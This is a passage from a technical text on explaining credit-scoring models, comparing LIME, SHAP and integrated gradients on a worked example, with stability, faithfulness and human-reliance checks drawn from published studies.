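| 0.4 to 1 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 1 | 3.38 | −0.09 |
| 0 to 1 | 2.59 | −0.24 |

The line fitted to the full range accounts for 88% of the variance in the log-odds, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that the slope near the applicant is right. Which slope is more useful depends on the size of the change. If the applicant lowers his utilisation from 0.9 to 0.7, his log-odds fall by 0.8. The slope of 4 predicts that exactly, while the slope of 2.59 predicts 0.52. If he lowers it to 0.1, his log-odds fall by 2. The slope of 4 then predicts a fall of 3.2, and the slope of 2.59 predicts 2.07.

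### Bins and samples in the tabular version

By default, the standard LIME software for tabular data records which of a sample's features match the applicant's, rather than fitting slopes to their values. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the procedure and derives what it returns when the number of samples is large. The software first divides each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set. For each sample, it picks one of each feature's bins uniformly at random and draws a value from a normal distribution truncated to that bin. The simplified description z′ contains a 1 for each feature whose bin matches the applicant's and a 0 for the others. For categorical features, according to the LIME package's documentation, the software draws values in proportion to their frequency in the training data and records whether each one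 equals the applicant's.

Each coefficient therefore describes the effect of being in the applicant's bin instead of another. Suppose past utilisation is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the bins meet at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Suppose also that the other two features again stay at the applicant's values. If the software draws values evenly within each bin, the average log-odds in the four bins are −2, −1.92, −1.1 and −0.1. The applicant is in the top bin, so his coefficient is −0.1 minus the average of the other three, or 1.57. The explanation would read "utilisation above 0.75: +1.57".

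| Utilisation | Log-odds | LIME coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | −0.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.76 | −0.56 | 1.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.57 |

Two applicants with utilisation of 0.76 and 0.99 get the same explanation although their log-odds differ by 0.92. An applicant at 0.74 gets a very different explanation from the applicant at 0.76, although their scores are almost the same. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for any model, the explanation depends only on the bins the case falls into, apart from sampling noise, so the coefficients can't in general add up to the individual score.

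The number of bins can matter even more. In one of their experiments with a linear model, changing from four bins to five reduced every coefficient to nearly zero. The case lay near the middle of each feature's range, so with five bins it fell in the central bin, where the average on either side cancelled out. They also prove that LIME gives an unused feature a coefficient of zero, apart from noise, and that for a linear model each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own.

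Binning also weakens the claim that the explanation is local. *Explainability Fact Sheets*, a 2019 framework for assessing explanation methods, points out that the samples come from the whole range of the data and that only the weights restore some locality. It doesn't say how much, but this can be calculated from LIME's default settings. The distance depends on how many features are in a different bin from the applicant's, and the default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. A sample that differs from the applicant on every feature therefore has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a sample that matches him on every feature, however many features there are. (Garreau and von Luxburg write the default as the square root of 0.75 times the number of features, which would make the weight 0.51.) At these settings, LIME compares the applicant's bins with the rest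 of the portfolio more than it examines his neighbourhood.

The software draws each feature independently, so it creates the same kind of impossible applicants as interventional SHAP does. Garreau and von Luxburg add that financial data often contain more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, so the samples may represent such data poorly.

### Random seeds and kernel width

LIME draws new samples on every run, so two runs on the same application can give different reasons. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, selecting the five most important features each time to explain a random forest of 500 trees. Only three features appeared consistently. The lasso adds to the problem because a small change in the samples can make it select a different feature.

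Fixing the random seed makes LIME draw the same samples each time, so an auditor can reproduce the result, but a different seed could have given a different list of reasons. Taking more samples reduces this variation. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the coefficients stabilize as the number of samples grows. Quadrupling that number roughly halves the noise.

Drawing more samples doesn't settle the choice of kernel width, because the coefficients converge to different values at different widths. In Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis of the binned version of LIME, very narrow kernels push all coefficients towards zero and very wide ones give every sample the same weight. Between these extremes, a coefficient can change sign. In a model trained on wine data, they found one feature that appeared to raise the prediction at one width and lower it at another. They recommend fairly wide kernels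 and find the default satisfactory, but wide kernels make the explanation less local in exchange for stability. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice as still unsettled. A strongly curved model calls for a narrow kernel, but an analyst who needs LIME usually doesn't know how curved the model is.

### LIME on Italian loan records

In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) tested LIME on 56,311 records pooled from several Italian financial institutions, in which 3% of borrowers were bad payers. They trained gradient-boosted trees on 20 features, which beat logistic regression by more than 3 points on the Gini index, a standard credit-scoring measure of how well a model ranks borrowers. They then ran LIME ten times on one borrower the model had correctly classed as a good payer, keeping seven features in each explanation.

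They measured stability by the average share of selected features that two runs have in common, and by how often the 95% confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap between two runs. With well-chosen settings both measures were high, and the leading reasons were a good credit bureau score and no months with unpaid instalments in the past year, which makes financial sense. With a poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty (a term that shrinks the coefficients), the ten runs gave inconsistent explanations of the same score. The second measure needs some caution, because imprecise coefficients have wide intervals, which overlap easily.

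LIME did worse on a version of the model with 100 features. Almost all of them received small coefficients of similar size, so the explanation couldn't separate important features from irrelevant ones. Visani and colleagues attribute this to the nearest and farthest samples being almost equally far from the case when there are many features, so that LIME gives them almost equal weights. They advise reducing the number of features before training the model, which considerably restricts a lender that wants to explain a model already in use.

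They think LIME has one advantage over SHAP. It returns a small model, so a customer can ask how many points an extra 5,000 euros of income would gain, provided the change is small enough for the local fit to hold. They also acknowledge that stable explanations may still be far from what the model computes. *Unlocking the Black Box* (Ye and Chen, 2025) applied LIME and SHAP to models trained on about 113,000 loans from the lending platform Prosper and concluded that the methods make complex models as explainable as simple ones. The study did not measure the stability or accuracy of the explanations, so it shows little more than that the software runs on such data.

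### Integrated gradients along a straight path

The gradient of a model is the set of its slopes with respect to each feature. For the credit model, it is (4, 4, 1) at the refused applicant but (0, 0, 1) at the baseline applicant, whose strain is zero. If we explained the baseline applicant's low score by the slopes at her application, we would conclude that neither utilisation nor the debt ratio mattered, although together they account for 2 of the 3 points between her and the refused applicant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that LIME can fail in the same way if its samples never leave the region where those two slopes are zero.

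Their remedy is to add up the slopes all the way from the baseline x′ to the case x. The integrated gradient of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case. The integral is the average slope of f with respect to feature i along that line, and the formula multiplies it by the feature's change from the baseline to the case.

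For the refused applicant, the line is u = 0.3 + 0.6α, d = 0.3 + 0.3α and m = α. The sum u + d is 0.6 + 0.9α, which passes 1 at α = 4/9. The slope for both utilisation and the debt ratio is therefore 0 up to that point and 4 after it, an average of 2.22 over the whole path. The slope for missed payments is 1 throughout.

| | Distance travelled | Average slope | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
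| Card utilisation | 0.6 | 2.22 | 1.33 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.3 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Total | | | 3.00 |

The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in log-odds between the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it corresponds to Shapley's efficiency axiom. They consider it especially valuable when the model's numeric output itself matters, such as when a model estimates insurance premiums from people's credit features.

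Software can't usually solve the integral exactly, so it replaces it with a sum over n equal steps:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/n) × Σ ∂f/∂x_i ( x′ + (k/n)(x − x′) ), for k = 1 to n.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference. They advise developers to compare the two and use more steps if they don't match. In the credit model, 20 steps give 1.44, 0.72 and 1.00, for a total of 3.16. This is 5.3% too high, so the result narrowly fails the check. With 50 steps the total is 3.016, an error of 0.5%. The check detects only numerical error, so an all-zeros baseline also passes it, with values of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 for the same applicant.

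A developer also has to choose which output to explain. Many networks end by converting log-odds into a probability, and integrating the gradient of that probability attributes 22.3 percentage points to utilisation, 11.8 to missed payments and 11.2 to the debt ratio. Missed payments contribute slightly more than the debt ratio when measured in probability, but much more in log-odds.

### Why the result differs from SHAP

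SHAP and integrated gradients both divide the same 3 points and agree on missed payments, but SHAP gives utilisation 1.4 and the debt ratio 0.6. SHAP changes one feature at a time, so its routes from the baseline to the applicant run along the edges of a box. Integrated gradients changes all the features together, along the box's diagonal. Utilisation and the debt ratio always have equal slopes in this model, so integrated gradients splits the 2 points of strain in proportion to how far each feature moves from its baseline, which is 0.6 to 0.3.

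SHAP and integrated gradients agree if every route stays on the same side of the bend. Both give 0.4, 1.2 and 1.0 when measured from the accepted applicant with a utilisation of 0.8 and a debt ratio of 0.3. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, show that they also agree for any smooth model that adds up separate effects of single features, and for simple products of features such as x₁x₂. They disagree for x₁x₂². If both features rise from 0 to 1, SHAP gives each of them 0.5, while integrated gradients gives x₁ one third and x₂ two thirds.

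The gap can be much wider. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, the input that limits it, while SHAP attributes half to each. They regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective. However, the integrated gradients answer is awkward to explain to a customer because it can change abruptly. If x₁ rises to 2.9, its attribution also rises to 2.9, but if x₁ rises to 3.1, its attribution drops to zero because x₂ is now the smaller input. In a model where higher x₁ can only mean higher risk, a slightly worse record would remove x₁ from the list of reasons. The SHAP value for x₁ would rise from 1.45 to 1.5. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023), which studies models with such one-directional effects, cites an earlier proof that Baseline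 Shapley never lowers a feature's attribution when the feature increases in such a model.

Feng and colleagues, who worked in model risk at Wells Fargo, tested how much the difference matters in practice. They simulated 10,000 cases from each of two known formulas, fitted neural networks to them and compared the two methods at 100 random points. The differences were not large, and fitting a network added little to the differences already present in the formula. The evidence is limited because the features were independent and both formulas were artificial. They conclude that the choice should be based on convenience and recommend Baseline Shapley because it also works for tree-based models.

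The axioms don't settle which method to choose either. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but SHAP averages over several paths and satisfies that condition too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers also found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. The paper offers four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a defined class of methods. These give a lender a reason to choose integrated gradients only if it prefers one of those sets to Shapley's.

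### Neural networks, text and trees

Software for training neural networks already computes gradients, so it can compute them for the inputs too. The number of steps doesn't grow with the number of features the way the number of coalitions does. Bends such as the one in max(0, u + d − 1) are common in neural networks but cause no difficulty, because the path normally crosses each at a single point. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the values match those for a smoothed version of the network.

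Text suits the method for the same reasons. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network uses. Integrated gradients gives a value to every number in the list, and the developer adds up these values for each token. In a letter that mentions reduced working hours, the result would show how much "hours" and "reduced" each added to the estimated risk. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this to a question classifier and found sensible cues, such as "how many" for a numerical answer, but the name "charles" also pushed the classifier towards a yes/no answer. For a translation network, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps because the slope of its output changes more often along the path.

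Integrated gradients doesn't work for tree ensembles, including the boosted trees that many lenders now use. A tree's output is constant between its splits and jumps at each one, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The tree in the TreeSHAP example contributed −0.2 for low utilisation and 1.0 when both utilisation and the debt ratio were high. Its output rises by 1.2 from the baseline applicant to the refused one, yet both features have an integrated gradient of zero. Using more integration steps doesn't help, and the completeness check fails by the full 1.2. The method does work for logistic regression, but in log-odds it only multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from the baseline, which an analyst can do by hand.

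Some lenders combine trees with neural networks. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extends integrated gradients to both kinds of model. It also covers a final step that converts the combined score into a rank, which US lenders use when they approve a fixed share of applications. Merrill and colleagues, who worked for ZestFinance, a vendor of lending models, claim that theirs is the only correct method under a small set of axioms. Feng and colleagues see less merit in it, because it simply uses Baseline Shapley where the model's output jumps. In a simpler combination, a language model supplies one risk indicator to a boosted model, and an analyst can explain the two steps separately. TreeSHAP gives the indicator's contribution to the credit score, and integrated gradients shows which words produced the indicator.

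### Baselines for categories, missing values and text

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and represents an absence of information, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. Both conditions are hard to apply to credit. In log-odds, a score of zero means a 50% chance of default, which is the refused applicant's own score, and an application with no income, no debts and no history is far from neutral. In experiments on tabular data, Haug and colleagues (2021) found in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* that the baseline can substantially change how well attributions separate relevant from irrelevant inputs, yet all-zeros baselines remain common.

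Categories usually enter a network as several columns, one per possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies. Suppose that renting adds 0.3 to the log-odds and owning a home subtracts 0.2. If the baseline has zeros in both columns, a tenant's housing status contributes 0.3, but this compares the tenant with someone who neither rents nor owns. If the baseline is a homeowner, the two columns contribute 0.3 and 0.2, and the analyst should report their sum, 0.5, as the effect of housing status. The straight path used by integrated gradients still passes through applicants who are half tenant and half owner. SHAP avoids these fractions if it treats the columns as one feature and swaps the whole category at once.

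Missing values are harder to handle because software often represents them with an arbitrary number. Suppose the baseline applicant has no recorded debt ratio and the lender's system stores −1. Her strain is still zero and her log-odds are still −3, so the gap remains 3.

| Code for the missing debt ratio | Integrated gradients: utilisation | Integrated gradients: debt ratio | SHAP: utilisation | SHAP: debt ratio |
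|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −99 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Integrated gradients gives the debt ratio almost all the credit in the second row only because −99 is far from 0.6. SHAP uses only the scores at the corners of the box, which are the same for both codes. If a model has its own way of filling in missing values, Merrill and colleagues consider it one natural solution to mark the absent features as missing and let the model handle them. This works for Shapley values, but it measures the effect of knowing a feature, and lenders may treat a missing record as a warning sign in itself.

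For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings as the baseline. No real letter has such embeddings, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small values, so zero approximates an unimportant word. In their translation example, they kept the markers for the start and end of the sentence and set only the rest to zero. A lender should record the network's score for this blank letter. If the network gives it a 20% probability of default, the word values explain only the difference between 20% and the real letter's score. LIME avoids artificial embeddings by deleting words, but deletion can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "I have not missed a payment" loses the word "not".

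An analyst who can't justify one baseline can average the explanations from several, but this isn't the same as using an average applicant as the baseline. For the two accepted applicants whose utilisation is 0.3 and 0.8, averaging the two explanations attributes 0.87 to utilisation and 0.93 to the debt ratio. A single baseline halfway between the applicants attributes 1.08 to utilisation and 0.92 to the debt ratio, which reverses their ranking.

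### The three methods side by side

| | SHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Model outputs; the trees themselves for TreeSHAP | Model outputs and training data or summary statistics | Gradients of the output with respect to the inputs |
| Choices to record | Baseline or background data, treatment of absent features, output scale, any sampling | Bins, kernel width, number of samples and of selected features, penalty, seed, output scale | Baseline, path, number of steps, output scale |
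| What the numbers sum to | Output minus the baseline or average output | No fixed total; with the intercept, they give the fitted model's prediction | Output minus the baseline output, apart from numerical error |
| Suitable models | Any; fastest for trees | Any, preferably with few features | Neural networks, including text models; not trees |
| Result for u, d and m in the credit model | 1.4, 0.6, 1.0 | Slopes of 4, 4, 1 very near the applicant | 1.33, 0.67, 1.0 |

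## Checking whether an attribution can be relied on

SHAP ranks missed payments second among the refused applicant's features and LIME's slopes rank them last, though neither calculation contains a mistake. A validator who receives such numbers for a real model has no correct answer to compare them with, so the tests have to be indirect. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, because if the software got the arithmetic wrong, there is no need to check whether the attribution describes the model well.

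### Numerical error and repeat runs

Comparing the total with the gap in the score can show that an integrated gradients calculation used too few steps. The comparison is much less useful for sampled SHAP values, because the usual samplers produce the right total by construction. Suppose a program estimates the applicant's SHAP values from four randomly drawn orders of the features. In one run out of 16, utilisation comes before the debt ratio in all four orders, and the program reports 0.8 for utilisation and 1.2 for the debt ratio instead of 1.4 and 0.6. The values still add up to 3, so the error would show up only in another run or one with many more samples.

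In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much SHAP explanations differ between repeat runs. They kept each trained model fixed and explained every test case five times, each time with a new random background of 100 cases. Their data included German Credit, with 988 borrowers, and Give Me Some Credit, with 45,000. They compared pairs of runs by the size of the change in the values and by the overlap between the top three features, and set a threshold for each measure from simulated random variation. Almost no pair crossed the threshold for size. The least stable model, a transformer neural network, crossed the threshold for top-three overlap in 28% of comparisons on German Credit and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. Its top feature differed in 43% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, but on German Credit the top feature kept first place in about 96%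 of runs.

When two features have similar attributions, a small change in the values can reverse their ranking. In the credit model, suppose the background consists of copies of the two accepted applicants whose utilisation is 0.3 and 0.8. If a sample of 100 contains 52 copies of the first applicant, the attribution is 0.92 for utilisation and 0.89 for the debt ratio. If it contains 48, the attributions are 0.88 and 0.91. A customer who receives a ranked list of reasons would see a different order.

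An analyst can make repeat runs agree by replacing the random background with a few cluster averages, but the agreement may be misleading. On Give Me Some Credit, between 78% and 90% of these explanations had a top three that differed from the full-background result by more than the threshold. For a decision tree, the figure was 89% with cluster averages and 6% with random samples. Hwang and colleagues also found that confident predictions did not reliably have stable explanations. They could not fully control the random choice of coalitions, so the background may not account for all the variation they measured. Exact TreeSHAP with a fixed background gives identical results on every run, so a repeat-run test cannot show whether the background was a sensible choice.

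### Small changes to the case

The next test is to alter the application slightly and recalculate the attribution. A common measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution within a chosen distance of the case. An attribution fails if it jumps when the score does not. If the applicant's utilisation rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the score and utilisation's SHAP value both rise by 0.04, as they should. LIME does badly on this test with its default bins, because a coefficient can jump when a feature crosses the edge of a bin. Passing doesn't show that an attribution is accurate, because a method that gave every applicant the same reasons would also pass.

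Unstable explanations can also come from an unstable model. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) combined four boosted-tree models and a neural network into one credit model, using a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. When they sorted the explained applicants into five groups of similar cases, the attributions within a group varied by more than their average size. But changing the inputs by about 1% also moved the predicted default probability by 7.8 percentage points on average, so a faithful explanation of this model could not be smooth.

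*A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck, 2025) extends these tests from single cases to whole datasets. They perturb synthetic and real credit data and measure how consistent the explanations remain, both for the portfolio and for individual borrowers. One of their measures, sequential rank agreement, compares rankings down to successive depths, so it can distinguish disagreement near the top from disagreement further down. They conclude that predictive performance alone is not enough to call a credit model reliable.

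### Retrained models

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and customers may wonder why the reasons for a decision changed when their records didn't. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models separated good and bad accounts about equally well. The credit limit was the most important feature in 96 of them, and Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.98. But one mid-ranked feature, whether the customer was using revolving credit in August, took 25 different ranks between 15th and 61st out of 79.

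Agreement about irrelevant features can inflate a figure like 0.98. All 100 models gave last place to the indicator for an eight-month payment delay in April, but that doesn't help someone who wants the main reasons. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared different types of model with accuracies within four percentage points of each other. Their full rankings of 47 features correlated at between 0.83 and 0.98. For the top five features, the average Jaccard similarity (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either) was only 0.44, roughly what two lists sharing three features would score.

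Portfolio rankings can nevertheless be very steady. In *CredWise* (2026), another study of credit risk, the SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018 had a correlation of 0.996 and the same top five features, even though the distribution of revolving credit utilisation had shifted noticeably since the training period. All these rankings are averages over many cases, and one borrower's reasons may vary more. Hwang and colleagues examined individual explanations and found that retraining generally changed them more than a new background did on small datasets such as German Credit, but less on Give Me Some Credit.

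An attribution that changes after retraining may still be correct. The two versions of the credit model with a duplicate utilisation figure gave every real applicant the same score but used different features. A lender has to explain the model that made the decision. However, the lender should be wary of presenting a reason as an established fact about the borrower if it appears with some random seeds and not others. Agreement among 100 models doesn't prove much about the data either, since they may all have learned the same flaw.

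### Randomised models

An attribution should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two tests of this. One replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time or cumulatively, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. Sarpong and Commey report that integrated gradients passed both tests, while guided backpropagation, a method for highlighting the important parts of an image, failed them. Their summary of published results has no entry for KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP or LIME, so a lender using those methods would have to run the tests itself. Trees have no weights to randomise, but a developer can retrain them on shuffled loan-default labels.

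In the credit model, replacing the weights of 4 and 1 with 0.5 and −2 changes the SHAP values from 1.4, 0.6 and 1.0 to 0.175, 0.075 and −2.0, so SHAP passes the test. A cruder method, which multiplies the slope at the applicant by the distance from the baseline, also passes because its values change from 2.4, 1.2 and 1.0 to 0.3, 0.15 and −2.0. It passes even though its original values add up to 4.6 instead of 3, so the test detects little beyond attributions that ignore the model.

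### Removing the top-ranked features

If the features with the largest attributions matter most, resetting them to their baseline values should change the score most. The table shows the effect of resetting some of the refused applicant's features.

| Features reset | Log-odds | Fall from the applicant's score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Debt ratio | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| Missed payments | −1.0 | 1.0 |
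| Utilisation and debt ratio | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Utilisation and missed payments | −3.0 | 3.0 |

Removing one feature at a time ranks the debt ratio second, which contradicts SHAP. Removing the features cumulatively supports SHAP, because resetting utilisation to 0.3 leaves no strain, and resetting the debt ratio after that changes nothing. These exact SHAP values therefore fail one common version of the test and pass another. The falls from removing each of the three features alone add up to 4.2, so no attribution that sums to 3 could match them all.

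Removing features can also create impossible applicants, as interventional SHAP does, and the score may change for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain), which masks the top-ranked features throughout the data, trains a new model and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking random features. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it tests what information the data contains more than what the original model uses. If a file has two identical utilisation columns and the original model uses only one, masking that column doesn't reduce the new model's accuracy because it can use the other.

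The test can also be too easy to pass, in which case it can't separate good attributions from bad ones. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) applied six explanation methods to a model trained on the German Credit dataset, and for every method the top-ranked feature alone was enough to reach 90% of the model's accuracy. About 70% of the borrowers in that dataset are good risks, so a rule that approves everyone is already right about 70% of the time. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where they conflict, because an attribution method that ranks highest on one often ranks lowest on another.

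### Models whose workings are known

Validators can also test an attribution method on a model when they already know at least part of what the model relies on. Bastings and colleagues insert an artificial clue into the training text, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. A lender could do this by adding a meaningless reference code to letters from borrowers who later defaulted. A method that misses the code is unlikely to find anything subtler, but one that finds it may still miss a combination of ordinary phrases.

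For tabular data, the analyst can simulate borrowers from a formula such as the credit model's. A missed payment always adds 1 to the log-odds, so a SHAP or integrated gradients value of 0.7 for missed payments would reveal a fault in the software. But the formula doesn't determine how to split strain's 2 points between utilisation and the debt ratio, so the analyst can't use it to show that a split of 1.4 and 0.6 is better than one of 1.33 and 0.67.

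Whoever controls the model or the baseline can make attributions misleading, which is a good reason for validators to run these checks themselves.

### When methods disagree

Many analysts check an attribution by running a second method and treating agreement as confirmation. Krishna and colleagues examined this practice in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements at once, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

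Pratama and Tseng found a similar pattern in their credit model. The average SHAP and LIME rankings shared 8 of their top 10 features, but the model has only 17 features, so two random top-ten lists would share about 6. On the eight shared features, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.43 (p = 0.18), though eight features are too few to rule out a real but modest correlation. The correlation also leaves out the most striking disagreement, because LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP and so wasn't among the eight.

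Agreement between methods can be just as hard to interpret as disagreement. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* reports that different versions of SHAP had the same top ten features on German Credit, and that LIME shared six of them. The SHAP versions estimate the same quantity, so their agreement mainly shows that the estimates are precise enough.

Sarpong and Commey advise checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features before treating a disagreement between them as a finding. The analyst should then compare the baselines and the treatment of absent features, and measure each method's sampling error against a larger run. The comparison by Pratama and Tseng doesn't meet this standard, because they averaged SHAP values over 100 applicants and LIME coefficients over 50, and the two methods measure different things. Their system merged the results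 into one ranking, which they now consider a mistake because averaging two conflicting rankings doesn't produce a consensus.

### Explanations written by language models

Loan officers and applicants seldom want a list of signed numbers, so some developers have a language model turn the attributions into prose. Pratama and Tseng gave Phi-2, a small model from 2023, the predicted default probability, the applicant's details and the four largest attributions with their signs. They checked whether the text named no features outside those four, gave the right direction for each feature it named and mentioned the most important one.

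The audit covered one case, a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The text failed all three checks. It left out the loan amount, which had by far the largest attribution. It said the applicant's age, income and loan purpose raised the risk, although all three had negative attributions. It also mentioned age, which was not among the four features supplied. One failure by a small, dated model can't establish an error rate, and a newer model might do much better. The checks are still useful because software can run them on every letter and substitute a standard template when a letter fails.

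A language model that estimates credit risk can also explain its estimate. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, had three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters estimate the probability of repayment for LendingClub loans, without training them on the task. LightGBM, a boosted-tree model trained on the loans, ranked borrowers better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73 compared with 0.61 to 0.67 for the language models (0.5 is chance). SHAP values for 250 loans showed that all the models relied on credit grades and income, but a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM and lowered it in the language models.

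The researchers also asked the language models whether each feature helps or harms an application. All three answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but for one of them, Gemma, the SHAP values indicated the opposite at high ratios. AlMarri and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's account of itself may not match what it computes. The evidence is weak, because they report this comparison for only two features and asked about each feature in general, not about particular loans. They also calculated the SHAP values from only four orders of the features and a background of five cluster averages. Hwang and colleagues found that this kind of background gives stable results that are often far from the full-data result. The mismatch could therefore come from the SHAP values as well as from Gemma's answer.

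### Whether attributions improve decisions

An attribution can pass every technical check and still not help the person who reads it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes an online experiment in which participants received recommendations from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved their decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with no detectable gain overall. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), when the AI was wrong, participants who saw feature-based explanations were less accurate than participants working without AI.

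Explanations by example did better in that study, and the participants who saw them outperformed both unaided people and the AI. This advantage may not generalise. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), a randomised experiment, found no evidence that showing people features, examples or both helped them judge when to rely on the AI, compared with showing them only its advice.

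Loan officers know their task better than most experimental participants, so these results may not carry over to them. However, expertise does not always prevent misplaced trust. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) cites a survey in which a large proportion of data scientists trusted explanation tools too much, especially the widely used ones.

A lender can run such an experiment with its own staff. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) offers a suitable design. Participants decided whether to grant loans with the help of an AI recommendation, and one group also saw feature importance scores. The recommendation was right for eight applications and wrong for four, with two mistaken approvals and two mistaken refusals. Including known errors matters because staff who accept every recommendation would otherwise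 appear to have excellent judgment.

### A completed reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist has entries for the assumptions behind an attribution and the results of some of these checks. A completed version for the refused applicant's SHAP values of 1.4, 0.6 and 1.0 could look like this.

| Item | Entry for the credit model |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | f = −3 + 4 × max(0, u + d − 1) + m; log-odds of default for one applicant with u = 0.9, d = 0.6, m = 1 |
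| 2. Features and display | Utilisation, debt ratio and missed payments; no grouping; signed values without rescaling |
| 3. Baseline | One accepted applicant with u = 0.3, d = 0.3, m = 0 and log-odds of −3 |
| 4. Absent features | Baseline values |
| 5. Coalitions | All eight |
| 6. Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity |
| 7. Approximation | None; no random seed; the values sum to 3, the full gap |
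| 8. Randomisation test | With weights of 0.5 and −2, the values become 0.175, 0.075 and −2.0 |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Resetting u, d or m alone lowers the log-odds by 2.0, 1.2 or 1.0; raising u by 0.01 raises its value by 0.04 and leaves the others unchanged |
| 10. Known problems | Utilisation and the debt ratio act jointly, so their split is a convention; with a baseline of u = 0.8, the debt ratio ranks first |

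The ninth entry shows why the list includes evidence as well as assumptions. Someone who saw only the SHAP values might expect that returning the debt ratio to its baseline would lower the log-odds by 0.6, but it would lower them by 1.2.

Sarpong and Commey's checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and it has no item for retraining. A lender that rebuilds its model every few months could add one by explaining the old and new versions' decisions on the same sample of applicants and recording how often the main reasons change.

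## Why input attributions cannot name internal concepts or predict the effect of a change

Every entry in the completed checklist is correct, but none refers to repayment strain, the only quantity the credit model computes between its features and its score. A better baseline or a larger sample would not have revealed it, because attributions depend only on how a model's output responds to its inputs. Attributions also don't show how much the score would change if the applicant changed one of those inputs.

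### Models that agree on every application

KernelSHAP and LIME run a model and record its outputs, so two models that give the same output for every possible application get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Integrated gradients also depend only on the function the model computes. Software calculates the gradients by working back through the network's layers, but each gradient is the slope of the output with respect to an input, and that slope is the same however the layers compute the function. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and require it of any attribution method. A network often has more weights than a function needs, so training from different starting points can produce different weights for the same function, and they don't want explanations to vary with those differences.

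The price of this property is that an attribution can't show which concept a network uses. The credit model has a unit for strain, s = max(0, u + d − 1). A developer could get exactly the same scores from a network with a unit for headroom, h = max(0, 1 − u − d), which measures how far u + d is below 1:

f = −7 + 4u + 4d + m + 4h.

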